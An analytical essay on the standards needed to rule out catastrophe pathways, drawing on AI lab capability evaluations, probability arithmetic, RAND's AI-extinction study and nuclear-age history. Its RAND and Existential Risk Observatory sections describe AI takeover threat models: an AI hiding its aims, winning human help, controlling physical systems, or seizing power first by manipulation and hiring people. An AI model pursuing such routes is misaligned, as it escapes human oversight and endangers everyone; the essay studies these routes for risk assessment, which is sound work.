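# What It Takes to Credibly Rule Out a Catastrophe Pathway

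## What it means to rule out a pathway

Ruling out a catastrophe pathway means arguing that a particular route to mass harm is closed, or so unlikely that nobody needs to act on it. In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with extra safeguards against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added them because it could no longer show that the model was unable to give dangerous help with such weapons, although it had not shown that the model could.

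Physicists have ruled out catastrophes before starting up particle accelerators, and nuclear engineers rule out certain kinds of reactor accident. In both fields, a single example would prove that a danger exists, but a proof of safety has to cover everything that someone might try or that might go wrong. Most rule-outs therefore fall short of proof, and the practical question is how far short they can fall before relying on them is reckless.

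### Pathways and threat models

A pathway is a sequence of steps by which a given actor or process could cause a given catastrophe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses the term "risk scenario" for nearly the same thing, an ordered chain of events that leads from one hazard to one concrete harm. According to the paper, a well-formed scenario contains the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order (including human actions), the points where a barrier may succeed or fail, and the final harm.

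A threat model is a wider description of who might cause harm and how. Meta, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat modelling as a structured way of identifying how different actors could use frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) to produce specific catastrophic outcomes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks down possible scenarios by actor, target and vector (the means of attack), then models only the most relevant combinations, since nobody can model them all. One threat model usually contains several pathways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, lists specific pathways under the threat model of an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting.

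*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) objects to the word "threat" because it suggests an enemy, and some risks from AI involve no clear threat actor. A reactor accident doesn't involve one either, and the word "pathway" covers both cases.

Because a pathway is a chain, its probability is a product:

P(pathway) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that the first step succeeds, and each later p is the chance that its step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If any of these is zero, the product is zero, so closing a pathway requires finding only one step that nobody can complete. But a catastrophe needs only one open pathway, and closing one leaves the others open. A pathway that nobody has broken into steps is also very hard to close, because there is no particular step to rule out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*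 makes roughly this criticism of Meta, which writes about mapping causal pathways to catastrophe but could, in the reviewers' view, identify the individual steps more precisely.

A negative argument is an argument that something dangerous cannot or will not happen. A rule-out is a conclusion drawn from negative arguments. It always has a scope and a period, even when the people making it don't state them. For example, "This model cannot help a novice build a weapon" is a claim about one model, one type of user and the tools available at the time.

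### Four verdicts that sound alike

People say "there is no evidence of danger" in four different situations. Suppose four neighbours worry that lead pipes are poisoning their drinking water.

- The first has replaced every pipe with plastic, so the pipes in her house cannot be a source of lead. The danger is shown impossible.
- The second has never looked behind the walls, but his house went up decades after local builders stopped using lead. The danger is shown very unlikely.
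- The third sent a sample of tap water to a laboratory, which detected no lead. Someone looked for the danger and did not find it.
- The fourth knows nothing about her pipes and has never tested the water. The danger was never examined.

All four can say that they have no evidence of lead in their water, but only the first two have a real argument about the pipes. The third has a null result, meaning that he searched for lead and didn't find it. The value of that result depends on whether his search would have found lead if it had been there. If he let the tap run for ten minutes before filling the bottle, he may have flushed away the very water that had stood in the pipes overnight. The fourth neighbour has neither an argument nor a test result, but someone told only that there was "no evidence of lead" couldn't distinguish her case from his.

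Even a claim that a pathway has been "shown impossible" is only as reliable as its premises. The first neighbour's proof fails if the plumber missed a length of old pipe under the kitchen floor.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research body, classifies the evidence on whether a substance causes cancer in people. GreenFacts, a site that condenses scientific reports for lay readers, lists four categories. Evidence is "sufficient" when researchers have seen a link and can exclude chance, bias and confounding (the influence of some third factor) with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" when the link is credible but these other explanations remain open. A separate category covers evidence suggesting that the substance does not cause cancer. The remaining category, "inadequate", covers both studies too weak to support a conclusion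 and the complete absence of human data, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether anyone has looked for a link.

IARC has also found it far easier to leave a substance undecided than to clear it. In the first 123 volumes of its assessments, it placed 499 agents in the class "not classifiable" and only one, caprolactam (a raw material for nylon), in the class "probably not carcinogenic". It would be a mistake to treat the 499 as either suspect or safe.

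Reports on AI models contain the same mixture. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that describes the model's tests, Anthropic said it ran no chemical-weapons evaluations of its own and drew instead on analysis by British and American government institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company, and Anthropic publishes none of them. Both dangers were examined, but a reader who finds no alarming chemical or nuclear result in the document learns much less than one who finds none in its long section on biology, where Anthropic described the tests and reported most of the scores.

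### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a danger in means showing that it exists, which takes a different test from ruling it out. A pupil who cannot add fractions has not mastered calculus, so a short test on fractions can rule calculus out. If the pupil passes, they may still not know calculus, and finding out takes a longer, harder exam.

Anthropic divides its evaluations along these lines. Each concerns a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Rule-out evaluations are comparatively easy for a model that has the dangerous ability, so a model that fails them probably lacks it. Rule-in evaluations are harder and require consistent, reliable success. They are also slower and more expensive because they typically involve uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Most of Anthropic's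 evaluations in 2025 were rule-out evaluations.

This design leaves a gap between ruling a threshold out and ruling it in. On one set of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the threshold out and a score above 80% as evidence for ruling it in. Scores in between called for more evaluation. A model can enter this gap quickly by passing the easy tests, then stay there for a long time.

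One reason a pathway may stay open is that cheap tests stop being informative as models improve. An older Anthropic model had already beaten human experts, who averaged about 22%, on a set of virology questions before Claude Opus 4 arrived, so the test could no longer rule anything out for a newer model. By August 2026 the problem had spread. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had less confidence in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) had already noted that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model nears a threshold.

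A deeper reason is that for some dangers nobody can run the decisive test. Computer security does allow such a test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in its coming model Astra. Under its policy, that means, roughly, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had this ability. In tests, the model had found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. Such tests can come very close to the feared act without doing harm because the target is the tester's own machine. No one can ethically do the same with a pandemic. Testers of biological risk have to rely on written plans, questions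 and partial tasks instead, and Anthropic conceded in its system card that it was not sure how uplift on such tests translates into uplift in the world.

So the biological question has stayed open for longer. Other developers reached the same position during 2025. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that several companies released models with heightened safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. In August 2026, more than a year after the release of Claude Opus 4, a news item on the brokerage site Webull reported that Anthropic was "acting as though" its models had crossed the threshold for helping people to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. This is a decision about safeguards, and it commits the company to less than a finding that the danger is real would.

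### Three ways to argue that a pathway is closed

Most negative arguments about catastrophe rest on one of three grounds, and each of them can fail in its own way.

A physical bottleneck is a material, energy or natural-law limit that a pathway must get past. Knowledge alone does not remove it. A law of nature binds everyone equally and does not weaken with time, so only this kind of limit can support the verdict "shown impossible". A scarce material limits only those who cannot get it. Both kinds of limit close only the pathways that depend on getting past them. For example, a burglar who cannot carry a grand piano down a fire escape alone may still be able to move it in a goods lift.

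A capability prerequisite is a skill or body of knowledge without which nobody can complete the pathway, even with the right equipment and instructions. In its 2025 report, Anthropic described making weapons of mass destruction as work that demands much knowledge and skill, often goes wrong, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. But skills spread, and tools can replace some of them. Specialists also disagree about how strong the barrier is to begin with. Those Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down, matters in biology, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated.

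When the potential cause of harm is an AI system, ruling out a pathway takes the form of an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the standard form, which is that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument then breaks "too weak" into specific abilities and gives evidence that the system lacks each one. The paper presents this only as a sketch and does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

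Defender advantage is the claim that protection will outpace attack in a given field. For example, a stolen bank card is worth little to a thief if the bank blocks it within minutes. The pathway is still physically possible, and the attacker may have all the necessary skill, so ruling it out depends on the defender continuing to work faster than the attacker. OpenAI wrote in its August announcement that models like Astra "should help defenders identify and address vulnerabilities before attackers do". That hope is reasonable and may well come true, but an expectation cannot by itself rule out a pathway.

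The case for ruling out a pathway is stronger when it rests on several grounds than on one, provided the grounds fail independently. They may not, since an AI model that both teaches a missing skill and finds software flaws would weaken the second and third grounds together.

### Two errors and their costs

Anyone who decides whether to keep guarding a pathway can go wrong in two directions: by dropping a real danger or by guarding against an unreal one. The costs are seldom equal, and a little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let C be the yearly cost of a safeguard, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, p the yearly chance of the catastrophe without the safeguard, and e the fraction of that chance which the safeguard removes. On expected cost alone, dropping the safeguard makes sense only when

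p < C / (e × L)

Suppose the safeguard costs $10 million a year and would stop half of all attempts, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Dropping the safeguard is then justified only if p, the annual probability of catastrophe without it, is below two in a million. An analyst who puts p at one in a hundred may rightly consider the catastrophe unlikely, but that estimate is 5,000 times the threshold.

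Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave an informal version of this reasoning to TIME magazine (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He said that most things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID killed millions, so the company preferred to lean towards caution when the case was unclear. Adding unnecessary safeguards is also reversible in a way that a pandemic is not. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the new safeguards if further study showed that the model did not need them.

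The formula has limits, though. Anyone can imagine a thousand pathways and assign each a tiny made-up probability, and if L is large enough, the inequality will require a guard on every one. The guards would all need the same money and the same few experts, so guarding against unreal dangers would leave less protection against real ones. Preventing this is the main reason to rule out pathways.

C is not always small, either. Anthropic said its filters would inevitably block some legitimate requests, and they also add to the computing cost of every conversation they cover. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Hindering the people who repair software leaves more flaws for attackers to use, so guarding too much against one pathway can keep another open.

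An unnecessary safeguard is also easier to notice than a wrongly dismissed danger. Customers encounter the safeguard every day and complain about it, while the danger gives no sign until it causes harm. A company or ministry that responds to complaints will therefore tend to become too quick to dismiss dangers, which is usually the more harmful mistake when the risks are catastrophic.

### Who makes the decision

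Scientists usually rule out a pathway by publishing a calculation that other scientists can check. Regulators set a standard and judge whether an operator's evidence meets it. Intelligence agencies judge whether a state or group has the means to carry out an attack. They mostly keep the evidence secret, so outsiders have to trust the agency's conclusion or discount it.

AI developers are newer to the task and hold an odd position, because the company that builds the product also decides whether it is dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Perrigo pointed out that Anthropic also judges its own compliance with its voluntary policy, and that breaking the policy would bring no outside penalty beyond possible damage to its reputation.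 However, the consultancy Deloitte graded some of Anthropic's biological tests, and Anthropic shares its full assessment with the outside partners who test its models. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results on weapons from the public because it considers them too sensitive to publish. This is a fair reason, but it leaves most readers unable to check how close a model came to the threshold.

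## Stating the claim and listing the routes

Nobody can test the sentence "that could never happen" until the speaker explains what "that" is and what "never" means. A testable claim about a pathway fixes five things:

- the outcome, meaning how bad the result must be before it counts
- the actor, and the money, equipment and help they can call on
- the period
- the conditions it takes for granted, such as working safeguards
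- the probability that a word like "never" stands for

A museum director might say that a thief could never get away with one of her paintings. A testable version would be that on any night next year, the chance that a lone thief with hand tools removes a painting is less than one in a thousand, provided that the alarm works and two guards are on duty. This may well be true, but it would not hold if the outcome were damage instead of theft, because a visitor could ruin a painting with a tin of paint at midday. It would also fail if the thief were a curator with keys, or if a power cut had silenced the alarm. The period matters just as much, since a risk of one in a thousand per night grows to about 97% over ten years if the nights are independent. A single theft would refute the claim that theft is impossible, but not the claim that its chance is less than one in a thousand per night.

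Public arguments about AI leave most of the claim unspecified. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. It reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The two figures are hard to compare because neither comes with a date, and things could go really badly in many ways that fall short of extinction.

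*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, is more careful. It distinguishes extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices about their future) and loss of control (AI systems hold political power but may leave people considerable freedom in private life). Its analysis covers the first three over a period of a few thousand years. The paper notes that doom is less probable when it is defined more strictly.

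Some claims also go out of date. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but that conclusion doesn't cover systems released later. Developers can also change what a claim means by redefining a capability threshold.

A claim about one outcome can easily be mistaken for a claim about another. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%, defining it as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This doesn't mean that an AI catastrophe before 2043 is almost ruled out. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain, an AI that did its harm through one exceptional act would not have to be cheap, versatile or widespread. Their estimate applies only to dangers that come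 from AI doing ordinary work in bulk.

A claim can also be too precise. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warned that overly precise premises can artificially narrow the scenarios under discussion. The museum director could be almost certain that no left-handed thief will strike on a Tuesday, but the paintings could still be stolen by someone else or on another day.

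### Multiplying the steps

Once the claim is settled, an analyst can break the pathway into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose there are six steps and attackers succeed at each one 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all six is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%.

Suppose instead that attackers differ. One in ten is highly competent and completes any step with 80% probability. The other nine each manage about 24%, so the average for each step is still 30%. A competent attacker completes all six steps with probability 0.8⁶, or 26%, which contributes 0.1 × 26% = 2.6% to the total. Everyone else together adds about 0.02%. The total is therefore about 2.6%, 36 times the earlier figure, although every average was correct. Anyone who completes five steps is almost certainly one of the competent attackers, so their chance of completing the sixth is about 79% rather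 than 30%.

Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's numbers, his chance of passing the remaining two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, is less critical of Silver. It says that low odds may have been reasonable in advance, and that the error was probably in the odds for the later stages. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the odds for the later stages should be higher.

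Yudkowsky also argued that people overlook alternative ways of reaching a stage, so they treat optional steps as required. He added that they favour middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. Even at a generous-sounding 80% each, ten steps have a combined probability of 11%.

He also attacked Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he knew of no serious alternative to the route he had modelled. He conceded that it is hard to imagine fully what one would have learned by the time the early steps had succeeded. His first version had also contained so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He still defended the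 method, noting that businesses routinely estimate how many prospects will become customers by multiplying the rates for each stage, which he thought worked much better than guessing the total.

Kaufman is right about the method, but a business can measure its rates on thousands of customers. For most steps towards a catastrophe, the analyst has only judgement to rely on, and Yudkowsky's complaints apply in those cases.

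Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that they had avoided the usual mistakes. They said their steps were generic enough to cover most routes, and that they had adjusted the later odds for a world in which the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they raised their estimates of the risk of war and regulation in a world where AGI was arriving.

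Even so, their result is less sensitive to the technology than it looks. If researchers were certain to find the algorithms, make AI learn quickly and run it for under $25 an hour, the seven remaining steps would still multiply to only about 10%. Five of those steps involve avoiding derailment by regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions. The odds of avoiding each range from 70% to 95%. None of these estimates looks extravagant by itself, but a reader who accepts all five has accepted a 62% chance that at least one derailment keeps the technology from arriving in time.

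Carlsmith used the same arithmetic to argue that a danger was serious. He multiplied his probabilities for six premises, from the feasibility of advanced AI agents to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. By May 2022, about a year after first sharing the report, he had raised this to more than 10%. His low and high estimates for each premise gave a range of about 1% to 40%. He accepted that long chains of premises can mislead, but noted that short ones can hide conditions the outcome requires. He got about 5% again when he restated the argument in three premises, but this is weak confirmation because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

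He also called his figure a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. A lower bound on the danger can be enough to raise an alarm, but ruling the danger out requires an upper bound, and the probability of one route doesn't provide one, however small it is.

### Adding up the routes

An upper bound requires all the routes. If there are k of them and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

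P(any) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ)

If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6%. If the routes tend to succeed or fail together, that chance could be as low as 1%. It can never exceed 10%, the sum of the individual chances. The sum is a convenient ceiling for a rule-out because it holds whether or not the routes are independent.

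The ceiling is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's problem, in which small overestimates accumulate across a long list of routes. Suppose an analyst gives twenty independent routes 5% each because smaller numbers feel overconfident. Their combined probability is 64%. If the right figure was 0.5% each, it should have been under 10%.

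Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by listing ways humanity might survive powerful AI. Scientific barriers might stop its development, governments might ban it, the AI's goals might turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four protections to fail, and they judge each one on the assumption that the earlier ones already have. If each has a one-in-three chance of failing on that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is about 1.2%. Getting below 0.1% requires each to have about an 82% chance of holding. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out significant risk this way would take unreasonable confidence. Their approach is useful because it requires optimists to say which protection they are counting on.

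No formula corrects for a route that nobody listed. Engineers draw fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into categories. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) studied how the form of such a diagram affects people's estimates of failure, and found that people were quite insensitive to what it left out.

### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Their hypothesis, which Vermeer stated in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team tried to disprove this, which would have taken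 only one convincing scenario.

The hypothesis requires every human being to die, so the collapse of civilisation doesn't count. The team assumed a hostile AI and asked only whether it could succeed. The hypothesis sets no time period, and it uses the word "conclusively" instead of a numerical probability, since the team doubted that numerical forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers. That word makes the hypothesis easier to defend than it first appears, because a scenario could be quite likely to work without being conclusive.

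The team came closest to a rule-out on nuclear war. If an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would still most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's finding that there is "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction.

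Disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought near-total lethality was probably achievable, so the main obstacle was the isolation of remote communities. They could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, nor could they rule it out.

Geoengineering, here meaning deliberate heating of the planet, was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would leave habitable places near the poles, but industry can make much stronger greenhouse gases on a large scale. The authors called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

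In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. RAND concluded that an attempt lacking any one of these would fail. Estimating the four probabilities separately and multiplying them could be misleading, because the requirements may well be met together, as the competent attacker's skills were. For example, a system that is very good at persuading people could probably also talk its way into control of physical systems.

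Vermeer accepted that someone might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. This left the team with one undecided route, one possible counterexample and no proof that a necessary capability would always be missing. The report also noted that a capable adversary might combine methods, using one to reach the survivors of another, and that a devastated population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The team therefore could not have ruled out these combinations by ruling out each route separately.

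### The route in which control goes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had left out the most important route, in which an AI takes control without killing everyone and could then cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. RAND had asked how an AI might kill everyone directly, but the Observatory argued that those who take power by force seldom kill all their subjects. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender.

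This is a good objection because an AI already in control has different needs from the attacker RAND considers. That attacker must hide until it succeeds, then survive the sudden loss of the people who run the power stations. An AI in control has less reason to hide, and it could keep those people working for decades while it built replacements. Isolation also protects remote communities much less when the AI has centuries to find them.

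The Rotterdam comparison is weaker. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their country, so the death toll is a poor measure of the force behind the demand. An AI would first need comparable power. The Observatory suggested that an AI might manipulate public opinion, or steal money and hire people, but conceded that this was speculative. The Observatory's route avoids some of RAND's later obstacles, but an AI would still have to persuade people and gain some control over physical systems.

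RAND's nuclear finding holds up after the debate only as a narrow claim that existing arsenals, whoever fires them, would very probably not kill every human being. The Observatory took little comfort from this, noting that RAND had treated two ways AI might trigger nuclear war as serious risks. Vermeer himself called such a war cataclysmic. The same evidence does not rule out AI causing mass death, short of extinction, through nuclear war.

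RAND also concluded that extinction was implausible unless some actor intended it. This holds up reasonably well for the three scenarios, each of which would take a long and deliberate effort, but not for the slow route, where an AI in control might let people die out through neglect. Similarly, the requirement that the AI operate without human maintainers constrains an attacker who kills quickly far more than one who can wait.

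RAND's findings about geoengineering and disease are enough to show that the general hypothesis fails as a rule-out, even without the Observatory's criticism. Vermeer's milder conclusion, that extinction would be "very hard" for AI to cause, is fair for the routes his team examined. The Observatory showed that RAND had left out a route, but not that the route was likely, and it wanted RAND to redo the analysis. A new study would first have to define how much control humanity must lose, to what kind of AI, by what date and against which defences.

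## Arguments from physical limits: the nuclear record

RAND came closest to ruling out a pathway when it argued that the world has too few nuclear warheads to kill everyone. This argument relies on a physical limit, but that limit is only the number of warheads governments have built so far, and they could build more. Anyone judging a claimed limit therefore has to ask whether it comes from a law of nature, a scarce resource or only the current state of engineering.

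Nobody can send a message from London to New York in under a hundredth of a second, because light takes longer than that. No airline passenger can make the trip in under four hours, but only because Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and nobody has replaced it. No passenger can make it in under an hour, because nobody has built an airliner that fast. Enough money could remove the last two limits, but not the first.

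The analyst then has to look for a way around the limit, such as a different method, a larger budget or a longer wait. A limit closes a pathway only if none of these works within the period the rule-out covers. The early nuclear age is a good test case because prominent people made firm claims about physical limits, and events soon showed whether several of those claims were right.

### Rutherford's moonshine

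On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a scientific meeting in Leicester. According to *The Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History, he called the energy from breaking down atoms "a very poor kind of thing" and said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of "these atoms" was "talking moonshine".

He had good experimental grounds. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them from a new type of accelerator, and nearly all the protons missed. If one proton in a million hits a nucleus and causes a reaction, that reaction releases far less energy than it took to accelerate all million protons. Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, calls the remark "perfectly reasonable" in this context.

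Rutherford was right about the proton beam, but physicists found a method that didn't need one. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in the same year as the speech. In a chain reaction, each splitting nucleus releases the particles that split the next ones, so the reaction continues without a beam. Szilard did not yet know of a nucleus that behaved this way. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons split uranium. Once the news was public, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

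So the limit was one of engineering, and physicists got past it by using a different method. Rutherford could not fairly have been expected to foresee fission. Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and for four years only one chemist suggested the explanation, with little influence. But anyone could have seen in 1933 that experiments with one method are weak evidence about methods that nobody has tried. Newspapers made Rutherford's claim even broader. Two days after the speech, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) told readers in New Zealand that experiments "had proved to be moonshine" the hope that splitting the atom would release great energy.

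### The Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American wartime atomic bomb programme), relied on two limits on the Soviet Union, one of which was its access to uranium. He chaired the Combined Development Trust, through which the United States and Britain tried to control the world's supply of uranium ore. In a letter of December 1945, filed as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, he reported that the Trust's nations appeared to control 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium.

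The other limit was industry. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb because he did not believe their industry could support the work. President Truman thought they would never succeed. In June 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the job would have taken the Soviets at least a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day of victory over Japan. They tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after that victory.

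CIA analysts came much closer, but their estimates got worse as they studied the question. Steury (2005) traces the sequence in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that one could arrive before 1953 and were almost certain that it couldn't before 1951. From July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

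Their confidence came largely from the ore supply. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore containing at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets did not have enough even of this low-grade ore. But by 1946 they were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. Low-grade ore is mostly a problem of cost, because a government can get as much uranium from 2% ore as from 50% ore by mining and processing 25 times as much of it.

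The Soviets also had uranium from outside their borders. In a cover note to the estimate of 1 July 1949, the State Department put their annual production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide, of which 470 to 700 tons came from abroad, mainly Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The head of the Soviet programme, whom Ord cites, thought that stocks captured in Germany had brought forward the first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. The shortage was real and probably delayed the bomb, but a delay of unknown length is a weak basis for ruling out a bomb before a given date.

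The analysts had evidence that their figures for ore were too low. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of this purity was useful for making uranium metal, and Steury says so much of it could only have had a nuclear use. A shipping document later showed that some of the calcium had gone to a Soviet uranium plant. The quantities implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

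In June 1947 the analysts dismissed the calcium, reasoning that "a project of this size cannot be supported by the estimated reserves". They should not have treated the estimate, which came from old surveys, as a fixed limit. The calcium was new evidence of how much uranium the Soviets expected to process, and it was the best available sign that the estimate was wrong.

The mid-1950 date was deliberately cautious rather than a best guess. According to the State Department's note, military planners used these estimates and wanted to be on the safe side, so the estimates assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. The note also contains a second supposed limit. If the Soviets made plutonium only in heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough for a bomb before mid-1951, because their stock of heavy water was the "absolutely limiting factor". Other reactors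 used graphite. American intelligence had no sign that the Soviets had suitable graphite, but according to the note such a reactor "cannot however be dismissed". The first Soviet production reactor used graphite.

Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), summarising a history by Michael Gordin, reports that the US Air Force correctly predicted when the Soviets would have a bomb, although other forecasts ran as late as 1970. One correct forecast among many could be luck, but it counts against the excuse that nobody could have expected a bomb so soon.

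### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the bomb, suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, the fusion would release more heat, and the reaction could spread around the world. His colleagues' calculations soon persuaded him that this would not happen. The fullest account of the reasoning is a classified report, LA-602, which Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in August 1946, a year after the first test.

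Any fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared two rates, and called the ratio between them the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy release

If this ratio stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction cannot sustain itself. The main loss comes from fast electrons, which give off X-rays as they slow down. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.

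Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three scientists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 post that works through the report, describes the main ones. The scientists assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision between two nitrogen nuclei would fuse them, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most productive likely reaction. Even so, energy losses were thousands of times greater than gains at lower temperatures and at least 1.6 times the gains at every temperature.

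A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin on its own, but it applied only at temperatures of many billions of degrees, and a bomb heats the air to a few million. By the report's figures, the bomb would also have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius, because energetic particles would escape a smaller one before passing on their energy. According to the 2026 post, this would have taken a bomb about a hundred million times more powerful than the Trinity bomb, tested in July 1945. Even then, the feared reaction would have spread only if the scientists had underestimated the energy release, which they had deliberately exaggerated.

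The report rules out one reaction but ends cautiously. In its last paragraphs, which the historian Alex Wellerstein highlights on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the scientists allowed for a "distant possibility" that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going. They added that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work "highly desirable".

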